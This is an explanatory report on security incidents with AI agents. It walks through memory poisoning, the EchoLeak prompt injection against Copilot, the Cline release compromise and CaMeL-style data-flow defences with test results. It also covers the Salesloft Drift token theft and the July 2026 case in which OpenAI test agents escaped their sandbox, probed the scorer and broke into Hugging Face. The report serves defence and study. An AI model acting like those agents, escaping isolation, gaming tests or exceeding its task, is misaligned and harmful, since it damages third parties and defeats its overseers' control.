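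A company without such records has to restore a dated copy of the memory, as it would for an agent that had drifted. Choosing the copy is harder after an attack, because a planted memory may lie unused for weeks and the latest copy that passes the usual tests may already contain it. Microsoft advises individual users to look through an assistant's saved memories, delete any they do not remember creating, and consider clearing the memory after following a questionable link.

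Restoring the memory files would not have been enough after MemoryTrap, because the altered settings would have kept supplying the attacker's text. Origin labels would not have stopped the attack either, because Motwani's method assumes that an attacker cannot reach the memory store, and Cisco's script wrote to the files directly. A hash could expose such tampering if the agent program calculated a new one after each of its own changes to the memory and checked the memory against it before the next session. Like database backups, the hashes and the clean copy would have to be kept out of an attacker's reach, which here means out of reach of scripts running under the user's account.

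## Instructions hidden in data: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Cline

Planting a false memory or changing a tool's description takes some preparation, but a single email or bug report can be enough for an attack if the agent that reads it has the wrong access. In June 2025, researchers showed that an email could have extracted confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. In February 2026, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of the coding agent Cline. A researcher had already warned the company that an attacker could obtain that credential through the title of a bug report.

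### One string of text

A language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, as David C argued in the comparison with SQL injection, and labelling messages by role does not create one. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that an agent program turns the whole conversation into one string of text each time it calls the model, so the role labels are just part of that text. Developers train models to give a user's request more weight than the contents of a web page, which makes a model less likely to obey a planted instruction but does not rule it out.

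A model that ignored every instruction in its data would also be less useful. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The agent has to read the list and follow the instructions in it. The origin of each line may be the only way to tell whether it is legitimate, as Siu and colleagues found with requested actions.

A planted instruction does the most damage when the agent that follows it has private data, reads outside text and can send information out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". To steal information, an attacker needs outside text to carry the instruction, private data to take and a way to send it out. Ordinary office tasks often need all three. In another example from Costa and colleagues,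 a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of those emails could tell the agent to send something else to a stranger.

### EchoLeak

Before answering a question, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the user's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats for relevant material and puts what it finds into the model's context window. Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but anyone can send an employee an email, and Copilot may retrieve that email later.

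Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, used this to build an attack it named EchoLeak, which it describes in Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attacker sends an employee an email that covers common office topics and also contains instructions for the model. When the employee asks Copilot about one of those topics, Copilot retrieves the email, and the model puts private information into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser automatically contacts that address when it displays the answer.

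The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question on a related subject, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. That is a small obstacle for someone who uses Copilot every day. The attack could expose anything in the context window at that moment, including earlier chat messages, retrieved documents and the names of the user and the organisation, but it could not extract the whole mailbox at once.

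Several protections failed together. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection let the email through because the email read like instructions to an employee. A second filter removed outside links and images from answers, but missed some ways of writing them. The browser could contact only approved sites, but one of them, a Microsoft service, would forward requests to any other address. Data could therefore leave when the browser displayed Copilot's answer. Copilot had no tool for sending data to strangers, so an administrator who reviewed its list of tools would have found nothing wrong.

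Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public announcement followed on 11 June. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia believes no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while NIST scored it 7.5 (high), according to GCVE's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both organisations judged that the attack was easy, needed no account and put confidentiality at serious risk. Microsoft gave the higher score because it also judged that the effects reached beyond the faulty component and that an attacker could alter some information.

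No one has reported a real attack. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. This assurance depends largely on Microsoft's own records, because employees would have noticed little. Aim Labs had even found a way to keep Copilot from naming the hostile email among its sources.

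### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers can install through npm, a public registry of software packages. On 21 December 2025, its makers added an automated GitHub workflow to sort issues, which are bug reports and requests. Anthropic's Claude would read and analyse each new issue. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run commands on the machine that hosted it.

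The workflow's GitHub permissions looked modest. It could read the project's code and write to issues but could not change the code. But it shared a cache (a store of files that workflows reuse to save time) with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases. Someone who took over the issue workflow could leave altered files in the cache for the release workflow to use, and the release workflow had access to the credentials for publishing Cline.

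Security researcher Adnan Khan found this route and reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. A reader replying to a post by LWN, a Linux news site, quoted Khan's timeline of what followed. Khan wrote again on 8 January, tried to reach the chief executive on 18 January and sent a last email on 7 February, but got no response. Khan published the findings on 9 February, 39 days after the first report.

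Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It replaced those for two stores that distribute its code-editor extension, but it deleted the wrong npm token. Cline then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed token, which still worked.

At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown person used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program itself was unchanged from the previous release, and the only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw, the agent that had deleted Summer Yue's emails, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 am, about eight hours later. It also deprecated version 2.3.0 and revoked the token.

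Cline's post-mortem gives no download count. The headline of the article that LWN shared gives a figure of 4,000 developer machines. This is better read as roughly 4,000 downloads, because automated build systems also download packages and one machine can download the same package several times.

How the thief got the token is less certain than the rest. Cline presents Khan's route as the explanation, and credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in its nightly workflows. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes an attacker exploiting the same flaw eight days after Khan's announcement, but Cline had removed the faulty workflow on the day of the announcement. If the token was stolen that way, somebody had probably taken it by then, and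 it remained usable until 17 February because Cline had failed to revoke it.

Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low, since OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. Cline compared its other published versions with the source code and found no further tampering. But the attacker could have used the same token to install a password-stealing program on users' machines.

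Cline dropped AI issue sorting and decided that any future automation of this kind would be read-only and unable to run commands. Its release workflows no longer use the shared cache. Cline now relies on proof of identity from GitHub for each release instead of a long-lived npm token, and each version carries a signed record of the code and workflow that produced it. Staff who replace a credential must test that the old one has stopped working. The company also began setting up a formal process for vulnerability reports, which might have prevented the incident had it existed earlier.

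### A leak and a foothold

In EchoLeak, text from outside an organisation could reach data inside it. In Cline's case, the planted text could give an attacker a foothold from which to reach the release process, so it did not have to reach anything secret directly.

| | EchoLeak | Cline |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text | An email | The title of an issue |
| Access that made it dangerous | Private data, and answers that could contact outside addresses | Commands, and a cache shared with the release workflow |
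| What an attacker could gain | Information in Copilot's context window | Credentials for publishing software |
| Who had to act afterwards | Microsoft | Cline, and everyone who had installed the bad version |
| Known harm | None | An unauthorised release, with about 4,000 downloads |

Willison's three conditions describe EchoLeak well but would have been a poor test for Cline's workflow. The project's code and issues were public, so a reviewer looking for private data the agent could read might have found none. The agent's ability to run commands was enough for an attack, because it let an attacker tamper with files that a more powerful program relied on. Cline concluded that letting a model run commands while it reads outsiders' text amounts to letting every GitHub user run them.

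An attacker using EchoLeak would have had to email each target and wait for them to ask Copilot a question, whereas someone who steals Cline's publishing credential can reach everyone who updates the program. The theft of tokens from the Salesloft Drift chatbot in August 2025 likewise harmed many customers at once.

### Judging text by its wording or its origin

Microsoft's and ServiceNow's filters were both meant to recognise hostile text, and ServiceNow's was on throughout Costello's test. Such filters are easy to add to an existing product and stop many crude attempts. But they can only estimate whether a text is an attack, and an attacker can keep rewording it. If a filter caught 99% of hostile emails, an attacker who sent 1,000 varied ones could still expect about ten to get through. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe this in *The LLMbda Calculus* as an arms race in which each detector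 prompts attackers to find a new way round it.

Data-flow tracking applies restrictions based on where text came from. It works like the enforced labels in Motwani's memory test, but covers all the data an agent handles and limits where each piece may go. In Costa and colleagues' project example, once the agent has read an email from outside, the program blocks it from sending anything to an external address, without having to determine whether the email was hostile.

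The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. The security specialist Schneier (2025) wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* that CaMeL appears to be an important advance.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate the method with an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. CaMeL handles this in four steps:

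1. A privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but not the channel. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It passes the channel's text to a quarantined model that has no tools and can return only the requested value, here an email address.
3. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from the address inherits those labels.
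4. Before the message goes out, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose someone plants a message in the channel with an instruction to forward the payroll. The privileged model never reads the message, and the quarantined model can act on it only by returning an unexpected value. The program has no step that forwards the payroll, so the instruction has no effect.

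*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can make only the tool calls its plan allows and that only trusted information shapes the plan. Outside data can still determine which planned branch the program takes.

The planted message could also make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The plan would then run as written and send the message to the wrong person. The policy in the fourth step is meant to prevent this. It might refuse any recipient that the user did not supply, but it would then refuse Bob's real address too, since that also came from the channel.

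### Fewer attacks and fewer finished tasks

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks that Siu and colleagues also used. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that the original version completed 67% of tasks.

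Peters-Gill and colleagues ran newer models on a version of AgentDojo that splits each job among several agents. They compared agents without a special defence, agents that each used CaMeL, and their own extension, multi-CaMeL. Each model faced 949 attacks under each setup, and the researchers separately measured task completion on 97 tasks without attacks. None of the attacks succeeded against multi-CaMeL.

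| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 69% | 54% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 28% | 13% | 7% |

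The researchers describe the drop in task completion as modest for the strongest models. That is fair for Fable 5 if one excludes the many harmless tasks it refused, possibly because it recognised the test. On the remaining 45, its completion rate fell from 91% to 84%. But the description understates the drop for GPT-5.5, which was about 21 percentage points, even though the attacks had not worked on that model without the defence. On a second set of tasks, from industrial maintenance, Fable 5 had the larger drop with multi-CaMeL, about 20 points compared with eight for GPT-5.5.

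The defence is still useful despite GPT-5.5's perfect score, because the test used a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people who adapted their attacks succeeded against every leading model. Newer models follow planted text less often, but only a structural defence gives a reason to expect the same result against an attack nobody has tried yet.

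Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model had to finish its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already included that possibility. Some agents also carried on with the wrong information. When one could not find data for the requested period, it returned data for a different period, and the agent that had asked for it continued without noticing.

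All of these figures come from tests with the policies switched off, so they cover the separation of plan and data but not the checks on where data may go. Garby and colleagues found that enabling those checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, CaMeL with its policies completed 49 of 97 tasks, even without an attack. Running two models also adds delay and expense. Tallam and Miller point out that a large company would have to write and maintain a policy for every tool.

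Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, tries to reduce this drawback by hiding untrusted results from the planning model only at steps where seeing them would restrict what the agent may do next. With its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, its extra components lowered completion by 6.3%.

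CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, checks a plan before the agent runs any of it. It converts the plan, which is a program, into a map of every path the program could take, and tests each path against rules, including rules about the order of steps. For example, a security team could require human approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of the fault and can write a new plan. The researchers made seven unsafe versions of one plan, and CaMeLoT caught all of them. A simplified CaMeL caught one, but most of the rules the researchers chose were ones they had picked because CaMeL cannot express them.

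### What can still get through

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The first two agents treated the instruction as data. But the coordinating agent then put the summary, with the instruction inside, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by passing such data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner cannot read.

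False information can also make an agent take the wrong branch of a sound plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. These agents need plans with about 40 tool calls, compared with five in AgentDojo, because the planner has to prepare for many possible screens. They kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included closing such notices. A policy can hardly help here, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

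Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's label tracking. CaMeL updates a label only when the program changes the labelled value. If a secret determines whether that change happens, an unchanged value can reveal the secret while still carrying a public label. Retrying refused plans can also leak a little information each time, because every refusal reveals something about the data. Their system, LLMbda, comes with computer-checked proofs that labelled information cannot leak in this way, apart from what a program reveals by never finishing. Attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks. LLMbda completed about as many of those tasks as CaMeL did without policies.

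These systems trust the user's request, and CaMeL and FIDES also trust the tool descriptions. The altered description in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration would therefore have reached the privileged model as trusted text. A company that uses data-flow tracking still needs to check, for example by comparing hashes, that its tools have not changed.

To stop EchoLeak, the tracking would have had to cover what Copilot displayed. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL does not inspect the agent's final answer, and the data escaped through Copilot's answer. A suitable rule would treat displaying an external web address as sending data, and forbid building one from private information. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, recommend access rules based on the data's origin and stricter limits on what the browser may contact.

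Cline had a simpler remedy available. An agent that sorts issues needs to read text and choose a label, which it can do without running commands. If it can only pick from a fixed list, a hostile issue can at worst get the wrong label. Data-flow tracking leaves some tasks unfinished, so it is worth using mainly for agents that cannot do their work without private data, outside text and a way to send something out.

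## Stolen access: the Salesloft Drift chatbot, August 2025

Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, and the breach described here is unrelated to drift in an agent's behaviour. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, bought the company behind the chatbot in 2024, according to The Record. Customers connect Drift to their other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. In August 2025 an intruder used access tokens stolen from Drift to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of organisations.

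### From a code repository to customers' records

Drift's connections used OAuth, a standard that lets a customer give another company's program access to an account with a token instead of a password. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that Salesloft held the tokens. Anyone who broke into Salesloft's cloud could therefore reach customers' Salesforce accounts, although most customers probably thought of Drift as just another approved app.

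The intruder took months to reach the tokens. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posts its security notices, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, and downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated for Salesloft, found that the intruder had also used GitHub tokens to look for secrets. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens for customers' connections.

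CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder first got into GitHub or why the tokens were in that cloud environment. Mandiant's closing summary does not explain either point.

Google's threat-intelligence team says the thefts from Salesforce began on 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that on 9 August the intruder also used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

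Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. This is not a count of confirmed thefts.

### What the intruder took

The most detailed account from a victim comes from Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift to let website visitors contact it. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days learning how the records were organised, how many there were and how many requests Salesforce allowed. On 17 August the intruder exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

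Cloudflare did not learn it was affected until 23 August, three days after Salesloft revoked the tokens. It notified its customers on 2 September, 16 days after the export.

Larsen and colleagues believe the intruder mainly wanted more credentials, because the intruder searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to AWS and Snowflake, a data-storage service. Some Cloudflare customers paste secrets into support cases, though the company does not ask them to. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse.

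Sprout Social, which makes software for managing social media accounts, reported less exposure. It said the intruder may have obtained business contact details and basic account information, but no support cases or keys. The harm to each company depended partly on what its staff and customers had entered into Salesforce.

### Why nobody had to deceive the model

The stolen tokens worked for anyone who presented them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents' identity problems, explains that such "bearer" tokens do not prove who is using them. When Salesforce received a valid token, it returned the records that token covered. Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform.

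The intruder sent the requests straight to Salesforce, so they never passed through Drift's language model. A prompt-injection filter, a stricter system prompt or a more cautious model would have made no difference. Data-flow tracking inside the chatbot would not have helped either, because the data never entered it.

The activity also appeared in the logs under Drift's own account, so someone who checked only the account name would have seen an approved application reading records it had permission to read. The network address was a better clue. Salesloft later told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published set of addresses, and its list of malicious addresses included the two used against Cloudflare.

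If Salesforce had accepted Cloudflare's Drift token only from Drift's own IP addresses, it would have refused those logins. An intruder already inside Drift's cloud might have managed to send the requests from there, but that would have taken more work and given Salesloft another chance to notice.

### Counting the blast radius

A simple way to estimate the blast radius of a breach like this is to multiply the number of customers whose tokens the supplier holds by the number of services each customer has connected and the number of permissions each token carries. Suppose 700 customers have each connected three services, and each token can read four kinds of record. Someone who steals all the tokens then has 700 × 3 × 4 = 8,400 separate permissions. The 700 comes from Google's estimate, the four is the number of kinds of Salesforce record that Larsen and colleagues list as targets, and the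 three is an assumption.

The table shows how the total falls as the customers and the supplier add restrictions one after another.

| Restriction added | Customers | Services | Permissions per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 3 | 4 | 8,400 |
| Each token can read only one kind of record. | 700 | 3 | 1 | 2,100 |
| Each customer disconnects two services it no longer needs. | 700 | 1 | 1 | 700 |
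| The supplier keeps tokens in ten separate stores, and the thief opens one. | 70 | 1 | 1 | 70 |

Customers can make the first two changes where the connected services offer narrower permissions, but only the supplier can separate the stores. A customer that had set up its connection carefully would still have depended on how Salesloft protected all its customers' tokens.

A fourth factor is how long the tokens were usable, which was about 12 days, or 288 hours, from 8 August to 20 August. Multiplying 8,400 permissions by 288 hours gives about 2.4 million permission-hours. The total would have been 8,400 permission-hours if every token had expired after one hour and the thief had been unable to renew it.

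That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the export from Cloudflare took less than four minutes. An hour would have been enough for an intruder who already knew what to copy. But this one first logged in four and a half days before starting the export, and a one-hour limit would have repeatedly interrupted the preparation in between.

The count also gives all permissions equal weight, although permission to read support cases was far more useful to the thief than permission to read job titles. It leaves out any other systems that the thief could have opened with working passwords from the stolen cases.

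### What each defence would have changed

**Short-lived credentials** would have helped only if the intruder could not renew them. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for US federal agencies and their cloud suppliers, recommends that access tokens generally last no more than an hour. A program that needs longer access can use a longer-lasting refresh token to obtain new access tokens. The Hacker News reports that the intruder stole refresh tokens as well, so hourly expiry alone might have achieved little.

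The draft therefore recommends extra protection for refresh tokens that programs use. One option is proof of possession, which requires the program to prove that it also holds a secret key, without sending that key with the token. A thief who has copied only the token cannot use it. This would have helped at Salesloft only if the key had been stored where an intruder in Drift's cloud could not read it, such as in dedicated hardware.

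Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its Salesforce integrations every week. A weekly change made at a random point in the week would have had about a two-in-three chance of falling between the intruder's first login and the export. Even then, it would not have stopped the export if the intruder could have gone back to Drift's cloud for the new secret.

**A separate identity for each agent** means that each agent has its own account and credentials, linked to the person or organisation it works for, instead of using an employee's login. Cloudflare's Drift connection already had its own account. This did not keep the intruder out, but it made the intruder's activity easier to trace, and Cloudflare could disable the account without locking out any employees. If Drift had used an administrator's login, investigators would have had to separate the theft from that person's ordinary work.

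**An inventory of connections** records each connected service, what its token allows and who is responsible for it. Salesloft first said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but on 28 August Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A company with a current inventory could have started replacing the tokens at once.

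A useful inventory also covers suppliers and copies of data. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, disconnected Drift and then looked into which of its own suppliers used it. While Salesforce was disconnected, Salesloft's own AI agents kept working from customer data they had copied earlier, and revoking a token does not delete such copies.

**Rapid revocation** worked fairly well for the Salesforce tokens, since Salesloft revoked them on the day it says it detected the problem. But detection came 12 days after the first known theft and about five months after the earliest date Mandiant gives for the intrusion. Faster revocation would have protected Cloudflare only if someone had noticed the intruder before 17 August.

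Revocation was less complete for other connections. Google revoked the tokens for Drift's email feature after confirming on 28 August that the intruder had used them. Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key had to revoke the key in that service. Salesloft was still asking them to do so on 5 September, when it took Drift offline. Drift returned on 16 September.

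Cutting off access also disrupts legitimate work. Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although Salesloft said there was no evidence of malicious activity in that product. For several days, customers could not synchronise records between the two systems. A company that has practised replacing its tokens one connection at a time can act on a warning sooner, because a false alarm disrupts less of its work.

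### Standards for agent identity

NIST published the final version of its token guidance on 15 September 2026 (NIST, 2026). According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the guidance covers how organisations issue, verify and revoke tokens. It applies to access by both people and software.

Work on agents in particular is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a NIST project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still asking for comments on the project's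 scope and on whether a demonstration was the best way to proceed. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

Companies can act before the project finishes. In *Back to the Future*, NIST writes that organisations can already use OAuth to issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and SPIFFE, another standard, to give each program its own identity. DPoP is a standard for proof of possession.

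Passing authority between agents is harder. If one agent asks a second to book a flight, the second should get permission to book only that flight, even if the first has access to the whole travel account. NIST points to a specification, Transaction Tokens, meant to carry such limits along the chain. Consumer agents pose another difficulty, because a website may be unable to tell an agent from the person who gave it a password.

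### An ordinary integration breach?

There is a good case that AI had little to do with this breach. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked it to a "third-party AI agent", but a calendar tool with the same permissions and its tokens in the same place would have exposed the same records. Larsen and colleagues' account would be almost the same if Drift had contained no language model. NIST acknowledges that long-lived tokens and excessive access have been problems for organisations for decades.

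Agents are still likely to make such breaches more common and more damaging. Adding connections makes an agent more useful, but it also increases two of the numbers in the blast-radius count. NIST reports that people often give agents their own passwords or long-lived keys because that is the quickest way to get the agents working. When an agent carries those secrets between tools, they can leak in more places. The agent may also use a secret it was never meant to have, as PocketOS's agent did.

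Unusual activity is also harder to recognise in an agent than in a conventional integration. A conventional integration repeats a few kinds of request, so a sudden export of every support case should stand out. An agent may do the same task differently each time, and it might export every case because somebody asked it to analyse them all.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. Proof of possession and address restrictions do not stop it, because the request comes from the right machine with the right key. A token with narrower permissions still limits the damage.

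## Speed and scale: the Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents took about three days to get from the public internet into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intruder at Salesloft had taken months to get from a code repository to customers' records. The agents acted without human direction and ran on OpenAI models that were being tested for hacking ability. OpenAI did not connect the agents with the intrusion until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

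In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and tries to turn that weakness into a working attack. OpenAI had left off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they got out through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of it to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

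### What the agents were after and what they reached

Some ExploitGym tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI, the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved in its internal tests. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up on them, and many looked for a way to cheat.

Hugging Face concluded from its logs that the agents had come to steal the answers. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, sent investigators to OpenAI and reached a slightly different view. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face's defenders could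 not have known either motive at the time, and would have had to respond to a criminal in the same way.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says they gained administrator-level access to one cluster, a group of servers managed together, and a privileged foothold in another. Hugging Face, the better authority on its own clusters, says they controlled several, according to the summary of its technical account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

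The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appear to hold challenges and solutions for ExploitGym and a similar test. They also read an internal database and some records of searches, but Hugging Face found no changes to public models, datasets or software packages. They tried twice to access the main production database but failed because it accepted connections only from approved network addresses. The same restriction could have protected Cloudflare's records from the Salesloft intruder.

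The agents took little, but SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure to recover.

The incident is hard to classify as one kind of failure. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face without being compromised themselves, since no outsider was steering them. Misconfiguration at both companies contributed. OpenAI gave many agents the same credential for the package service, and Hugging Face had mistakenly given a shared internal account administrator rights. The agents also went far beyond their assigned task, which looks like drift, although OpenAI's later review found that such probing had already become more common during the research model's training, so the tendency predated the test.

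### How each company found out

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and this system identified an attack by connecting several weak signals. The agents were most active on Saturday 11 July, but the system did not mark the alert as critical, so it did not immediately page the staff on call. Hugging Face said this delayed its response. Staff shut down the dataset service and cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July.

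OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice that something was wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. |
| 4–5 July | The package service failed under the agents' activity, and staff found signs of an administrator-level compromise. | It replaced the service, fixed the known flaw and resumed the tests on 7 July. |
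| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by unidentified AI agents. | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC reported unusual use of internal accounts. | It began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. | It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the attack. |

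The shared credentials showed that OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident, which OpenAI announced on 21 July. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

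The alert on 19 July concerned agents that were still attacking OpenAI's own systems six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. OpenAI responded to it too slowly. In the five and a half hours before OpenAI began stopping the runs, agents read 956 secrets from a credential store and took full control of another machine.

### What 163 actions an hour can do

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to its summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The true number is probably higher, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it reconstructed. Over just under 108 hours, the recovered actions average about 163 an hour, or one every 22 seconds.

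A person can type commands that fast, but not day and night for four and a half days. At the same pace, one person working eight hours a day would have needed more than 13 days.

Activity also varied widely around the average from day to day. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the Italian technology firm noze, gives daily figures from Hugging Face's account. There were 1,135 actions on Friday 10 July, or about 47 an hour. On Saturday, once the agents had a way in, there were 7,677, or about 320 an hour.

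Hugging Face's reports describe a single agent, but Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 700 took part in the attack. Dividing 17,600 actions by 700 agents gives only about 25 each. This is a rough estimate at best, because the two figures come from different, incomplete records, but it suggests that the attack depended much more on the number of agents and their persistence than on how fast any one of them acted.

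An attacker that keeps trying can fail almost every time and still get in. Most of the agents' actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets the attacker further, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is then 1 − 0.999^*N*, or about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. Making 1,000 attempts would take about six hours at 163 an hour, but more than six working days for a person making 20 careful attempts an hour.

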